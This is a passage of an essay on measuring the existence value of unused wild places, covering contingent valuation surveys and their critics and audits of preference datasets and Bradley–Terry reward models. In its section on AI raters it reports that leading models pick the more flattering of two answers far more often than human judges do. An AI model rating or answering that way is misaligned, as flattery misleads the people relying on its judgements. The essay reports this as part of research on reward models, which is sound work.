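A second approach is to describe a place that people cannot use. In their 2001 review, Carson and colleagues give the example of a choice between a strip mine and a wildlife sanctuary that will be closed to visitors. Anyone who votes for the sanctuary must want something other than a visit. The remote valley works the same way, provided respondents believe nobody will ever go there. A choice experiment can instead make visitor access one of the attributes, so respondents sometimes choose between a protected valley with a footpath and one without.

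Analysts can also estimate non-use value by subtracting use value, estimated from behaviour such as what visitors spend on travel, from the survey's total. Any error in either estimate carries over into the difference. If a lake's total value is estimated at $100 per household, give or take $20, and its use value at $80, give or take $15, its non-use value could be anything from zero to $55. Aldred complained that asking people to divide up their own payment requires them to do the same subtraction in their heads.

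Even an estimate that excludes all use value would combine existence value with bequest value. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, an article in *Resources* magazine, suggests that people who will never visit Prince William Sound may want to preserve it for future generations or may simply feel responsible for it. A survey could try to separate these motives with the scenario in which a landslide buries the valley in thirty years, though respondents might find it hard to believe. For most real places, a tester will have to accept a benchmark for total or non-use value and ask the model about the same benefits.

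### Current practice and what it means for a benchmark

Only some of the NOAA panel's advice has held up. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) still endorses presenting the question as a public vote that advises the government. But researchers never widely followed the advice to interview people in person, and the panel wrote before internet surveys and did not consider choice experiments. Faccioli and Moeltner report that the single yes-or-no vote is still widely regarded as the most robust format. It tends to produce higher values than an open-ended question about the same change, so anyone who gives a language model a survey question should use the wording and format that the original respondents saw.

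Government analysts seldom commission a new survey for each decision. The EPA's 2024 guidelines describe benefit transfer, which applies values from existing studies to a new case, as the main way to put a money value on the benefits of regulation. Under the guidelines, analysts should value effects in money where they can, quantify other effects where possible, and describe the rest in words. They should generally keep even highly uncertain benefits in the calculation. A model advising the energy ministry could reasonably do the same, and describe the loss of the valley without inventing a price for it.

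Transferring a value from one country or decade to another requires adjusting for income. In *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024) collected 861 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 402 contingent valuation studies published since 2000. They estimated an income elasticity of about 0.8 (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.6 to 1.0), meaning that where incomes are 10 per cent higher, people are willing to pay about 8 per cent more. The studies cover many kinds of ecosystem services, so the figure may not hold for existence value alone.

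Values also rise over time, because people grow richer while nature becomes scarcer. Drupp and colleagues multiply the elasticity by the gap between the growth rates of ordinary goods and ecosystem services. They find that the value of ecosystem services relative to ordinary goods rises by about 2.2 per cent a year. At that rate, it increases by roughly half in twenty years. A benchmark from the 1990s would therefore be too low today even after correcting for inflation, and a model's estimate could exceed it and still undervalue the place.

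Income also affects how much weight each household gets in a survey's dollar total. A rich household that cares mildly about the valley may offer more than a poor one that cares a great deal. In preference data, a rater's choice normally counts the same whatever the rater earns. A tester who compares a reward model with a survey should therefore look at how many people voted for protection at each cost, as well as the total they would pay.

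## Whether the surveys measure a real preference

A person can answer every question in a careful survey without a settled idea of what a valley is worth to them. Critics of contingent valuation think this is what usually happens, and that the dollar figures reflect the survey's wording or a general sympathy with nature. If the critics are right, testers have no human value to compare a reward model with.

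Many researchers on both sides have worked for a party to the dispute. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review by the economist Richard Carson, several critics testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson, the method's most persistent defender, worked for the government side on the *Exxon Valdez* claim.

### Insensitivity to scope

People who care about birds should pay more to save 200,000 of them than to save 2,000. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues tested this for Exxon in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Migrating waterfowl in the middle of the United States were dying after landing on ponds of waste oil that they mistook for water. The researchers stopped about 1,200 adults in two shopping malls in Georgia and asked them to write down the most their household would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. One group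 read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Individual answers varied widely, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed, but a rough calculation from the published spread suggests that people would pay at most about 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

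Defenders reply that the questionnaire gave people a reason to treat the three programmes alike, because it also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of a population of 8.5 million. Carson (2012) argues that many professional ecologists would also have considered those differences unimportant. He reports that the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment in a shopping mall with shares of 1 and 10 per cent and found a sizeable and statistically significant difference in what people would pay.

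In a Danish survey reported in *The effects of spatial framing and attribute range*, Uggeldahl, Lundhede and colleagues asked people to vote on an annual tax to restore nature in a square of 100 square kilometres. The improvement was measured on a biodiversity index from 0 to 100. Some people saw the change in the square itself, which ranged from 4 to 38 points. Others saw the same change as an increase in Denmark's average, which ranged from 0.010 to 0.091 points. Households would pay an estimated 1,334 kroner a year more for the largest improvement than for the smallest when shown the local figures, but only 177 kroner more when shown the national ones. A tester could therefore find people sensitive or almost insensitive to scope, depending on which figures the survey gave them.

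Other surveys have produced results like the bird study's. Kahneman and Knetsch found that Toronto residents would pay barely more to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean the lakes of a single region. McFadden and Leonard found that residents of four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. But in most tests, people's answers have depended at least partly on the amount of the good. In a 2001 review, Carson and colleagues counted 35 studies since 1984 in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good. The groups gave significantly different answers in 31 of them. Almost two-thirds of the studies concerned goods that people valued mainly for reasons other than use.

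In *Valuing public goods* (1992), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that the response is weak because people are buying a good feeling, which they called "the purchase of moral satisfaction". Someone who offers $25 for a good cause may feel just as virtuous whether the money saves one lake or a hundred. This would be a serious problem for a benchmark, because the amount offered would measure the value of giving rather than the value of the lake.

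Later evidence mostly goes against the idea that respondents are paying for moral satisfaction. If people wanted to look generous, they should offer less in private, but when half the respondents to a version of the *Exxon Valdez* survey voted by sealed envelope and locked box, the estimates hardly changed. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports eleven experiments whose results generally did not fit the idea of a warm glow from taking part. Bishop (2018) adds that similar effects occur when people buy ordinary private goods with real money, where moral satisfaction is an implausible motive. The dollar figures remain doubtful, however, because Baron and Greene still found people insensitive to quantity. In one of their experiments, saving ten times as many lives made no difference to what people would pay.

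### Whether the response is large enough

A statistically significant response to scope can still be far too small. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that the usual test doesn't assess the size of the response. They found only three studies with enough information to judge it, and criticised one of these, by Chapman and others, for finding too small an effect. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted the study and that their criticism was therefore invalid.

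Economic theory requires that what people would pay for one part of a wilderness, plus what they would then pay for the rest, equal what they would pay for the whole. They need not pay twice as much for twice as much wilderness, because the second half may matter less to them once the first is safe. Suppose one group of households would pay $40 to save the northern half of the remote valley. Researchers tell a second group that the northern half is already safe and has cost them $40, and find that these households would pay $20 more for the southern half. A third group should then offer about $60 for the whole valley. If it offers only $45, the survey fails the adding-up test.

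The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed the adding-up test, and Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied it in *An adding-up test on contingent valuations of river and lake quality* (2017). Their data failed the test, but the same data can pass when analysts estimate willingness to pay in other ways, so the result is not decisive. The test also awkwardly requires people to imagine that they already own and have paid for something they have only just heard of. Carson notes that students failed it in an experiment with coffee and pizza, so the failure is not unique to surveys about nature, but that doesn't make the dollar figures more accurate.

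A good's value also depends on what people consider before it. Kemp and Maxwell found that people would pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but only $0.29 when they first chose a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up. Carson and colleagues reply that theory predicts some difference. They imagine people in Chicago who would pay $100 for cleaner air at home and then $30 for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. If asked about the canyon first, the same people might pay $60 for it and then $70 for Chicago. The package is worth $130 either way, but neither part has a single value. A person who has already bought one improvement has less money left and may see less need for another.

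Kahneman and his colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the sums are too small to affect anyone's budget, and if lakes were such close substitutes, polluters could satisfy the public by cleaning up a few of them. Carson and colleagues answer that such intuitions come from shopping, where people choose how much to buy, and that the effects can be much larger when a government fixes the amount. Even so, a fall from $85 to 29 cents would require a very strong effect. In practice, this means a survey figure for one valley should not be multiplied by the number of valleys in the country.

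Evidence since 2020 has not settled whether the surveys measure a real preference. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. The main result was ambiguous, since the amounts differed significantly in the statistical sense in only one comparison, which involved the very large spill. People may also have good reasons to offer about the same amount whatever the scale of a project. They may doubt that a government can deliver a very large one, or want a few more wolves but not many more.

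### Stated and actual payments

Saying yes to a tax in a survey costs nothing, so people may agree to more than they would really pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. In a meta-analysis of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, Murphy and others (2005) found a median ratio of 1.35, or $135 promised for every $100 people would pay. A few studies found far larger gaps, which raised the mean ratio.

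Carson doubts that these comparisons apply to a good survey. Many come from experiments in which researchers repeatedly told students that their answers would have no effect, whereas a well-designed survey tells people that the government may act on the results and tax them accordingly. Economists call questions asked this way consequential, and Carson and Groves (2007) showed in theory that they give people the same incentives as a binding ballot.

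People can encourage a charity appeal by pledging money and then leave the giving to others. The gap between pledges and actual gifts is therefore poor evidence that people would also overstate what they would pay in a compulsory tax.

Researchers can check survey values against behaviour when people use the good being valued. Carson and others collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies, many of them about outdoor recreation. The survey values were on average 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour, such as what anglers spend on travel. This is reassuring about surveys in general but is little evidence that they measure existence value, which leaves no such behaviour to compare them with.

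Votes provide a closer check in a few American cases where researchers asked survey questions worded almost the same as a real ballot measure. According to Carson, the survey results match the votes well, and understate support if researchers count "don't know" as no. These measures typically combine use and non-use value, and voters have heard weeks of argument that survey respondents have not. Still, the votes are the nearest thing to a real purchase of existence value, and comparing them with the surveys gives no sign that surveys exaggerate it tenfold.

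### Attitudes expressed in dollars

Even an honest answer to a consequential question might not express an economic preference. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that people mostly report how strongly they feel about a subject, using dollars as a rating scale. Respondents imagine a typical case, such as an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feeling about that image determines the amount they give. The number of birds has little influence because it doesn't change the image.

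Their main evidence comes from *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), in which Kahneman and Ritov surveyed 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum. The visitors read short descriptions of up to 19 of 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some said what they would pay. Others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for the remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. When the researchers ranked the 37 problems by the average answer on each measure, the ranking by dollars closely resembled the other three, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84.

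This result alone doesn't show which of the two theories is right, because people with genuine economic preferences would also pay more for things they consider important. People given a one-sentence description also have little to go on except a feeling. But Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which 190 people answered five surveys of realistic length, on subjects including wolves, salmon and the air in the Grand Canyon. The rankings by dollars and by ratings were again similar.

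The strongest evidence for the attitude theory is that a change of context can reverse people's priorities. Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about a bone-marrow cancer that was becoming more common among the elderly. Visitors who had seen only one problem expected more satisfaction from helping if it was the reefs (an average rating of 3.54) than if it was the cancer (2.84). When visitors had already considered the other problem, the cancer averaged 4.18 and the reefs 3.24. The researchers' explanation is that people compare reef damage with other environmental problems, among which it seems serious, until they have a more pressing disease to compare it with.

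People also respond to who caused the harm. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), Kahneman and others found that people would pay somewhat more to deal with a threat from human activity than with a natural one. They might therefore pay more to save the valley from a dam than from a landslide, even if the damage were the same. Part of their answer would then express disapproval of the ministry.

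Another objection is that people have no value for an obscure place until they are surveyed about it, and form one on the spot. If so, the same person might give quite different answers on different days. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (Jorgensen, 2023) reviews studies in which the same people were surveyed twice. In the methodologically sound studies, the correlation between the two sets of answers was mostly between 0.50 and 0.70, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. People's answers are far from random, but one person's answer is only a rough guide to what that person will say next time.

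Carson and colleagues think it is normal to form a preference only when a decision requires it. People vote for new politicians and buy novels they haven't read. A good survey takes twenty to forty minutes to explain something that may cost a household as much as a meal in a new restaurant, which is longer than most diners spend researching one. Average answers can also be more stable than individual ones. When researchers repeated the *Exxon Valdez* survey with different people two years later, the estimates were almost identical. But the average could also be stable because many people construct their answers in the same way from the same questionnaire. Changing the description, as the Danish researchers did, can reveal this, but repeating the same survey can't rule it out.

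### Protest answers and refusals to trade

Some respondents reject the question. Economists call an answer a protest if the person says no, or offers nothing, for a reason other than the value of the good. In the bird study, 8 per cent of people offered nothing and gave such a reason, for example that their household should not have to pay. Another 17 per cent wrote no number. Desvousges and colleagues left out both groups and some very high answers, which together made up 29 per cent of the sample. They report that a survey on visibility in the Grand Canyon excluded about 10 per cent of answers, and one on an oil spill off Washington State about 40 per cent.

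The Danish survey had each person vote on six proposals and asked people for their reasons. The researchers classified 12 to 16 per cent of respondents as protesters, depending on the version of the survey. Among those who voted against all six, 3 to 9 per cent chose the explanation that pricing biodiversity was morally wrong because it has "a value in itself". More said that higher taxes were unfair, or that they wanted biodiversity to improve but did not think they should pay for it.

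People who refuse to trade nature against money may vote yes to every proposal. Among the Danes who supported all six proposals, between 35 and 43 per cent said that the country should improve biodiversity "no matter how much it costs". Across all six versions of the survey, they made up about 9 per cent of the 6,357 people who completed it. Only about 1 per cent voted no throughout because biodiversity has a value in itself. An analyst who looked only at people who always voted no would therefore miss most of those who refuse the trade on principle.

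Uggeldahl and colleagues removed both groups before estimating willingness to pay, as well as others whose votes did not seem to reflect their real preferences, leaving roughly three-quarters of the sample. This makes sense for estimating an average, since someone who accepts any price has no maximum to include. But it is wrong for testing whether a model resembles people, because a substantial minority of people claim they would accept any price to protect nature. Some of them might change their minds if faced with a large enough bill, but a survey that offers only ordinary tax increases cannot show how many.

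### Hausman against Carson

Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman concluded in 1994 that a government would do better to leave such benefits unquantified than to use figures from contingent valuation. They argued that Congress would have to decide anyway and that a survey would not help it. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman wrote that he had once been merely dubious about the method, but that nearly twenty more years of research had left three problems unsolved: hypothetical bias, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to lose it, and insensitivity to scope.

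Hausman considered scope the hardest of these problems to fix. He believed that respondents often had no stable preferences and were "inventing their answers on the fly". He thought the surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solved the problems. He preferred to leave the decision to the political process or to experts, who could work out the cost of restoring a damaged place.

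Carson replied in the same issue that leaving out a value people care about amounts to setting it at zero, "which is never likely to be the right choice". He also doubted that restoration could replace a measure of public loss, since taken to an extreme, that approach would let a developer destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for them with enough prairie in Nebraska. He pointed out that the gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up also occurs in real markets, and that theory predicts a large gap when a good has no close substitute, as is the case with Prince William Sound.

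Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, asked whether a survey estimate had become better than no estimate, and reviewed how researchers had answered the objections. Carson cites their favourable comparison of surveys with actual votes. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, accused Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively. They presented their reply as a defence of continuing research, without claiming that the method's supporters had won.

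Carson has the stronger argument on whether people respond to scope at all, because most tests show that they do. Hausman's doubts about the size of the response are harder to dismiss, since few studies can measure whether it is adequate. But his conclusion that surveys should have no weight goes too far for testing a reward model. A court that awards billions of dollars in damages needs a much more accurate figure than a tester who wants to know whether a model treats a valley as worthless.

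### What kind of benchmark survives

The surveys are most reliable on the direction of people's preferences. In many surveys, a good share of households say they would pay something to protect places they do not expect to use, and fewer say so as the cost rises. Whatever the correct dollar figure is, a model that assigns no penalty to the loss of such a place does not reflect the preferences of a great many people.

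Rankings of places of the same kind are fairly reliable. Dollar amounts and ratings put environmental problems in much the same order, which supports using a ranking of threatened valleys as a benchmark. Rankings across different kinds of goods are less reliable, as the example of the reefs and the cancer shows. For those rankings, people and the model should see the same alternatives together, because either might rank them differently when considering them one at a time.

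A dollar value should be given as a range. The invented survey in the previous section gave a cautious mean of $62.50 per household for the valley. Dividing by 1.35 to allow for typical hypothetical bias lowers this to about $46, while spreading households evenly across each interval raises it to $83.50. Even that range is too narrow, because it leaves out the effects of context and description, which can change some values severalfold. The survey also asked what people would pay to keep the valley, which is usually less than they would accept for losing it. Spash, in the journal *Environmental Values*, criticises the habit of defending the lower figure as "conservative". A model could give up the valley to save each household $40 and still be within the human range, but not to save each household a penny.

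The comparison should also include the protesters and refusers whom economists usually remove. The model should get the same description as the respondents, including whether it gives the number of birds or their share of the population.

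## What preference data contain about nature

The surveys provide a rough human benchmark for testing reward models. The first place to look for existence value in a reward model is the preference data that developers train it on. Developers ask raters only which answer is better, not what a valley is worth.

### What raters are asked and who they are

Instructions to raters vary between preference datasets. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the answer that was more "helpful and harmless". Other researchers wanted to record personal values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what makes an answer good. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe Community Alignment, a Meta dataset whose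 raters were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | Which answer is more helpful and harmless |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | How good each answer is |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Which answer best fits their own preferences and values |

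Even the most personal of these instructions differs greatly from a valuation survey. The *Exxon Valdez* interviewers spent about twenty minutes describing one spill and one plan before they asked for a vote on a stated tax. A typical Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons on many subjects, and nobody told her what a bog contains or how many are left. She was judging pieces of writing and gave up nothing by choosing one over another, so her choices show at best the direction of her preference, not how much she would give up for it.

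The instructions also affect which subjects come up. Both PRISM and Community Alignment invited people to talk to the model about something that represents their values, and suggested work, religion, family, relationships, politics or culture, but not nature. Kirk and colleagues separately asked PRISM's participants to describe their values in their own words, and common themes were honesty, hard work and empathy. Some of these people may care about wild places without thinking to say so.

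Community Alignment also has 1,146 prompts that the researchers prepared with the help of a language model. These prompts cover everyday uses such as writing, travel and planning, and the researchers told the model to avoid politics. A question about whether a ministry should flood a valley might well have counted as political.

The raters are not representative of the public. HH-RLHF's 115 raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so a few people with strong feelings about nature, or none, could skew the whole dataset. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues say the sample skews white, Western and educated. Meta recruited raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. All of them needed some English, many people over 55 struggled with the software, and 69 per cent of the Indian raters were men. PRISM and Meta both offer subsets balanced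 by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. The better valuation surveys, by contrast, start from a random sample of households.

### Answers that agree with each other

Raters can't show a preference about nature if the answers they compare don't differ on it, and language models' answers can be very similar. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on 60 everyday prompts, using two scales that social scientists developed to compare values across countries. One scale runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include giving high priority to environmental protection. The models' answers in English fell almost entirely on the self-expression side. On average, only 30 per cent of prompts produced at least one answer that leaned towards survival values in a set of four from the same model.

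The scale measures existence value only crudely, because it combines environmental protection with gender equality, tolerance and political participation. But the same thing could easily happen with the reservoir. If all four answers include a polite sentence about biodiversity, a rater who cares about the valley and one who doesn't may choose the same answer. PRISM's designers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to stop length from swaying raters. This limit leaves little room to recommend a dam site and say what the dam would destroy.

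For Community Alignment, the researchers had one model write several answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". In their tests, this raised the share of prompts with at least one survival-leaning answer from 30 to 53 per cent. It also led the model to mention the environment in many answers.

### Sorting the data by value

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), the broadest audit of values in preference data, has no category for nature. The team drew its list of seven human values from 120 academic articles. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF with the dominant value in each. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

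In the hand-labelled sample, 37 per cent of items fell under information seeking and 31 per cent under wisdom and knowledge. The rarest category was justice and human and animal rights, with 203 items, or 3.1 per cent. Animal rights here means protection from abuse, and Obi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why he can't hit his dog. They put environmental sustainability under well-being and peace, which they define by human thriving. Neither category covers wild places that nobody uses. This may be because the articles they drew on came from nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies, none of which specialises in the environment.

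The classifier put 1.76 per cent of the answers that raters chose, and the same share of those they rejected, under justice and rights. These equal shares don't show that raters were indifferent to animals, because the classifier's input included the user's question as well as the answer, and was limited to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so the two shares would be close whatever the raters felt. The classifier also gave each item only one value, so a question about where to build a dam would probably count as information seeking, even if one of the answers expressed grief over the valley. The audit shows that moral subjects are a small part of these data, but it could not have detected existence value.

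### Why raters rejected answers about sustainability

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) audited seven datasets with a newer method that needs no list of values. It looks for recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that captures its content, then subtracted one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learned to represent each difference using a few features from a set of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers checked these descriptions on 300 other pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

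This separates two questions that Obi and colleagues' method runs together: whether the answers differ over something, and whether raters favour one side. In six of the seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and PRISM, none of the features that the researchers could describe reliably concerned nature. In Community Alignment, three did:

- An emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options appeared as a difference in 13 per cent of pairs, and lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points.
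- An emphasis on outdoor activities in nature appeared in 10 per cent, and lowered it by 3 points.
- Leaving out social justice, the environment and themes to do with AI and data appeared in 10 per cent, and raised it by 5 points.

The first figure is one of the largest effects in the dataset. But Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to the environment, partly because 75 per cent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The rejected answers are more convincing evidence than the raters' politics. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer said sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of being online. Most people who love wild places would probably have rejected these answers too. The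 instruction to represent diverse values probably led the model to write an environmentalist's answer to questions that had nothing to do with the environment.

Irrelevance may not explain all of the effect. Its strength differed significantly between countries and between political groups. It also varied between raters, with an average of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22 on the statistical model's scale. If it follows a bell curve across raters, as the model assumes, about one rater in ten leaned towards the sustainable answer. One rater praised an answer about a paella restaurant in Barcelona for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients, which are relevant to choosing a restaurant.

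These results are weak evidence about existence value. Second-hand suits and web hosts that run on renewable energy cut pollution, but choosing them doesn't decide whether a particular wild place survives. A rater could reject both and still vote to save the valley. The 34 points matter because a reward model may learn to mark down any mention of the environment, including in answers where it belongs.

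Other methods can miss such a pattern. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose written principles that would explain raters' choices, such as a preference for direct answers. Movva and colleagues ran this method on the same data and found that it tended to miss specific dislikes, including the dislike of sustainability.

The method can also miss rare subjects. The rarest features listed, such as whether an answer says anything substantial about Israel and Palestine, appear in 1 or 2 per cent of pairs. Allowing 128 features instead of 32 for Community Alignment raised the number of distinct and reliable ones from 24 to 72. In HH-RLHF, the features captured only about 30 per cent of what a reward model could predict about raters' choices. The lack of a nature feature in six datasets therefore means that answers seldom differ over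 nature, but it doesn't show which answers raters prefer when they do.

### How often conservation comes up

None of these audits counts the prompts about conservation. Surveys of how people use language models help little, because their categories describe tasks, not subjects. In PRISM's survey, 49 per cent of participants said they used language models for research overviews, 37 per cent for professional work, 31 per cent for creative writing and 27 per cent for programming. A question about a wetland could fall under any of the first three. Kirk and colleagues also sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics, but 30 per cent of the prompts fitted none of them, and prompts about a subject as narrow as an unvisited valley could easily be among those.

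If we assume that one comparison in a thousand concerns conservation, HH-RLHF would contain about 170 of them, PRISM 27 and Community Alignment 230. Many of these would be unusable for studying existence value because the answers being compared agree about nature or differ only over its uses.

### When the rater is an AI system

The raters discussed so far have been people, but language models also judge answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people judged which answers were helpful, while a language model used written principles to judge which were harmless. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) write in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that language models are increasingly used in place of human judgement in both training and evaluation. Developers rarely disclose what share of their comparisons comes from people, so it is hard to say how much human judgement has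 been replaced.

Researchers may also replace human choices later. For one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and answers but used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick the preferred answers. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 human choices in data from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, because its users had preferred harmful answers to refusals.

An AI rater can apply a written rule fairly well if the rule says what to look for. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o which values to compare, it scored 86 per cent against their own labels on one scale and 78 per cent on the other. A developer could therefore write a rule that favours answers which count the loss of unused places, and get data that seem to show a lot of existence value. But the data would record the opinion of whoever wrote the rule. If the rules never mention nature, the AI rater's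 choices will depend on what it picked up in training. Those choices might resemble public opinion, but nobody can assume so without comparing them with people's choices.

A rule may also have little effect if it is one of many. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a description of a user's values and style, and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. The best judges were right more than 99 per cent of the time when given only the relevant statements, but none reached 75 per cent when given the user's full profile, which included about 200 statements of value. The design explains part of this gap, because the researchers kept only questions that a strong model had answered correctly from the relevant statements. Still, a model could overlook a principle about wild nature in a long list in the same way.

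AI raters have their own biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading models chose the more flattering of two answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of human judges chose it about half the time. When a user plainly wants the dam, an AI rater might therefore favour the reply that agrees, where a human rater would not. When inspecting a dataset, it helps to find out who or what made each choice, and to count human and AI choices separately.

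### Counting the pairs that matter

To find out whether a dataset contains existence value, a tester can narrow it down in four steps.

1. Find the prompts where wild nature is at stake. A search for words such as "wetland", "species" and "logging" will find the obvious ones. It will miss the official who asks only for the cheapest reservoir site, so a language model should also look for decisions that would damage a wild place nobody mentions. People should then read a random sample of the prompts that both searches passed over, to estimate how many they missed.

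2. Keep the pairs in which one answer counts the loss of the place or species and the other doesn't. At least two people should make this judgement without knowing which answer the rater chose. Pairs in which nature is irrelevant to the request, like the website and the formal outfit, should go.

3. Remove the pairs in which the answer that defends the valley also appeals to its uses, animal suffering, the climate or future generations, since the rater may have chosen it for those reasons. A pair can stay if both answers give these reasons equally and differ only over whether the valley's existence matters.

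4. Count how often raters chose the answer that counts the loss, and allow for style. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the first part for features such as formatting in 2,500 pairs used to train reward models. Where only one answer was organised as a list, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time.

Style can easily hide a preference about nature. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of a list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, and a thoughtful paragraph about a valley is usually prose. A tester can separate the two by fitting a formula like the one Movva and colleagues used:

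Probability that A wins = σ(α + β × nature + γ × length + δ × format)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Nature" is 1 if only answer A counts the loss and −1 if only answer B does, and the other two terms measure how the answers differ in length and format. Fitting the model means finding the values of α, β, γ and δ that best match the raters' choices. If β is above zero, raters tended to prefer answers that count the loss, after allowing for length and format.

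The numbers can shrink quickly. The figures below are invented, for a dataset of 200,000 comparisons.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Wild nature is at stake in the prompt | 1,000 |
| One relevant answer counts the loss and the other doesn't | 150 |
| Use and similar concerns don't explain the difference | 60 |
| **Raters chose the answer that counts the loss** | **36** |

In 60 per cent of the remaining pairs, raters chose the answer that counts the loss, but with only 60 pairs this could easily be chance, even before adjusting for style.

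Raters' own explanations can help with the third step. Community Alignment includes a written reason for 44 per cent of its comparisons, and a rater who writes that the valley "should just be left alone" tells the tester more than her choice alone could. But these reasons are incomplete. When Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of them with the features most active in each pair, 60 per cent matched at least one feature, against 33 per cent when the features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

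If too few pairs remain, the tester can write new ones and show them to people, adapting a method that Ghate and colleagues used to test models. They had GPT-4o write two answers to the same prompt with opposite values, then rewrite each in 16 styles, so that they could compare answers that differed in values but matched in style. For the valley, both answers would recommend the same dam, but only one would treat the loss of the valley as a harm. The results would show which answer raters prefer when they have a choice that the original dataset may never have included.

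## What fitting a reward model keeps and loses

Raters may favour answers that give weight to the loss of a wild place, and the reward model may still fail to learn that preference. A developer fits the model by turning thousands of raters' choices into a single rule for scoring answers. That rule can miss a preference that only a few comparisons reveal. It also reflects how often people chose an answer, which is a poor guide to how much they cared. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

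### The Bradley–Terry model

Most developers fit reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common method. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

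If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

The developer adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent, and 2.30 if it was 10 per cent. Developers call the total the loss. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), notes that this is logistic regression on differences in reward.

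Because only differences between scores matter, adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. A score of 3 for an answer about the valley means nothing by itself, so a tester can compare it only with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Even then, the difference predicts how often raters will choose one answer over the other, but doesn't measure how much they would give up for it.

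### When the answers never differ over nature

A very simple reward model might score answers like this:

r = a × (counts the loss of the valley) + b × (clarity).

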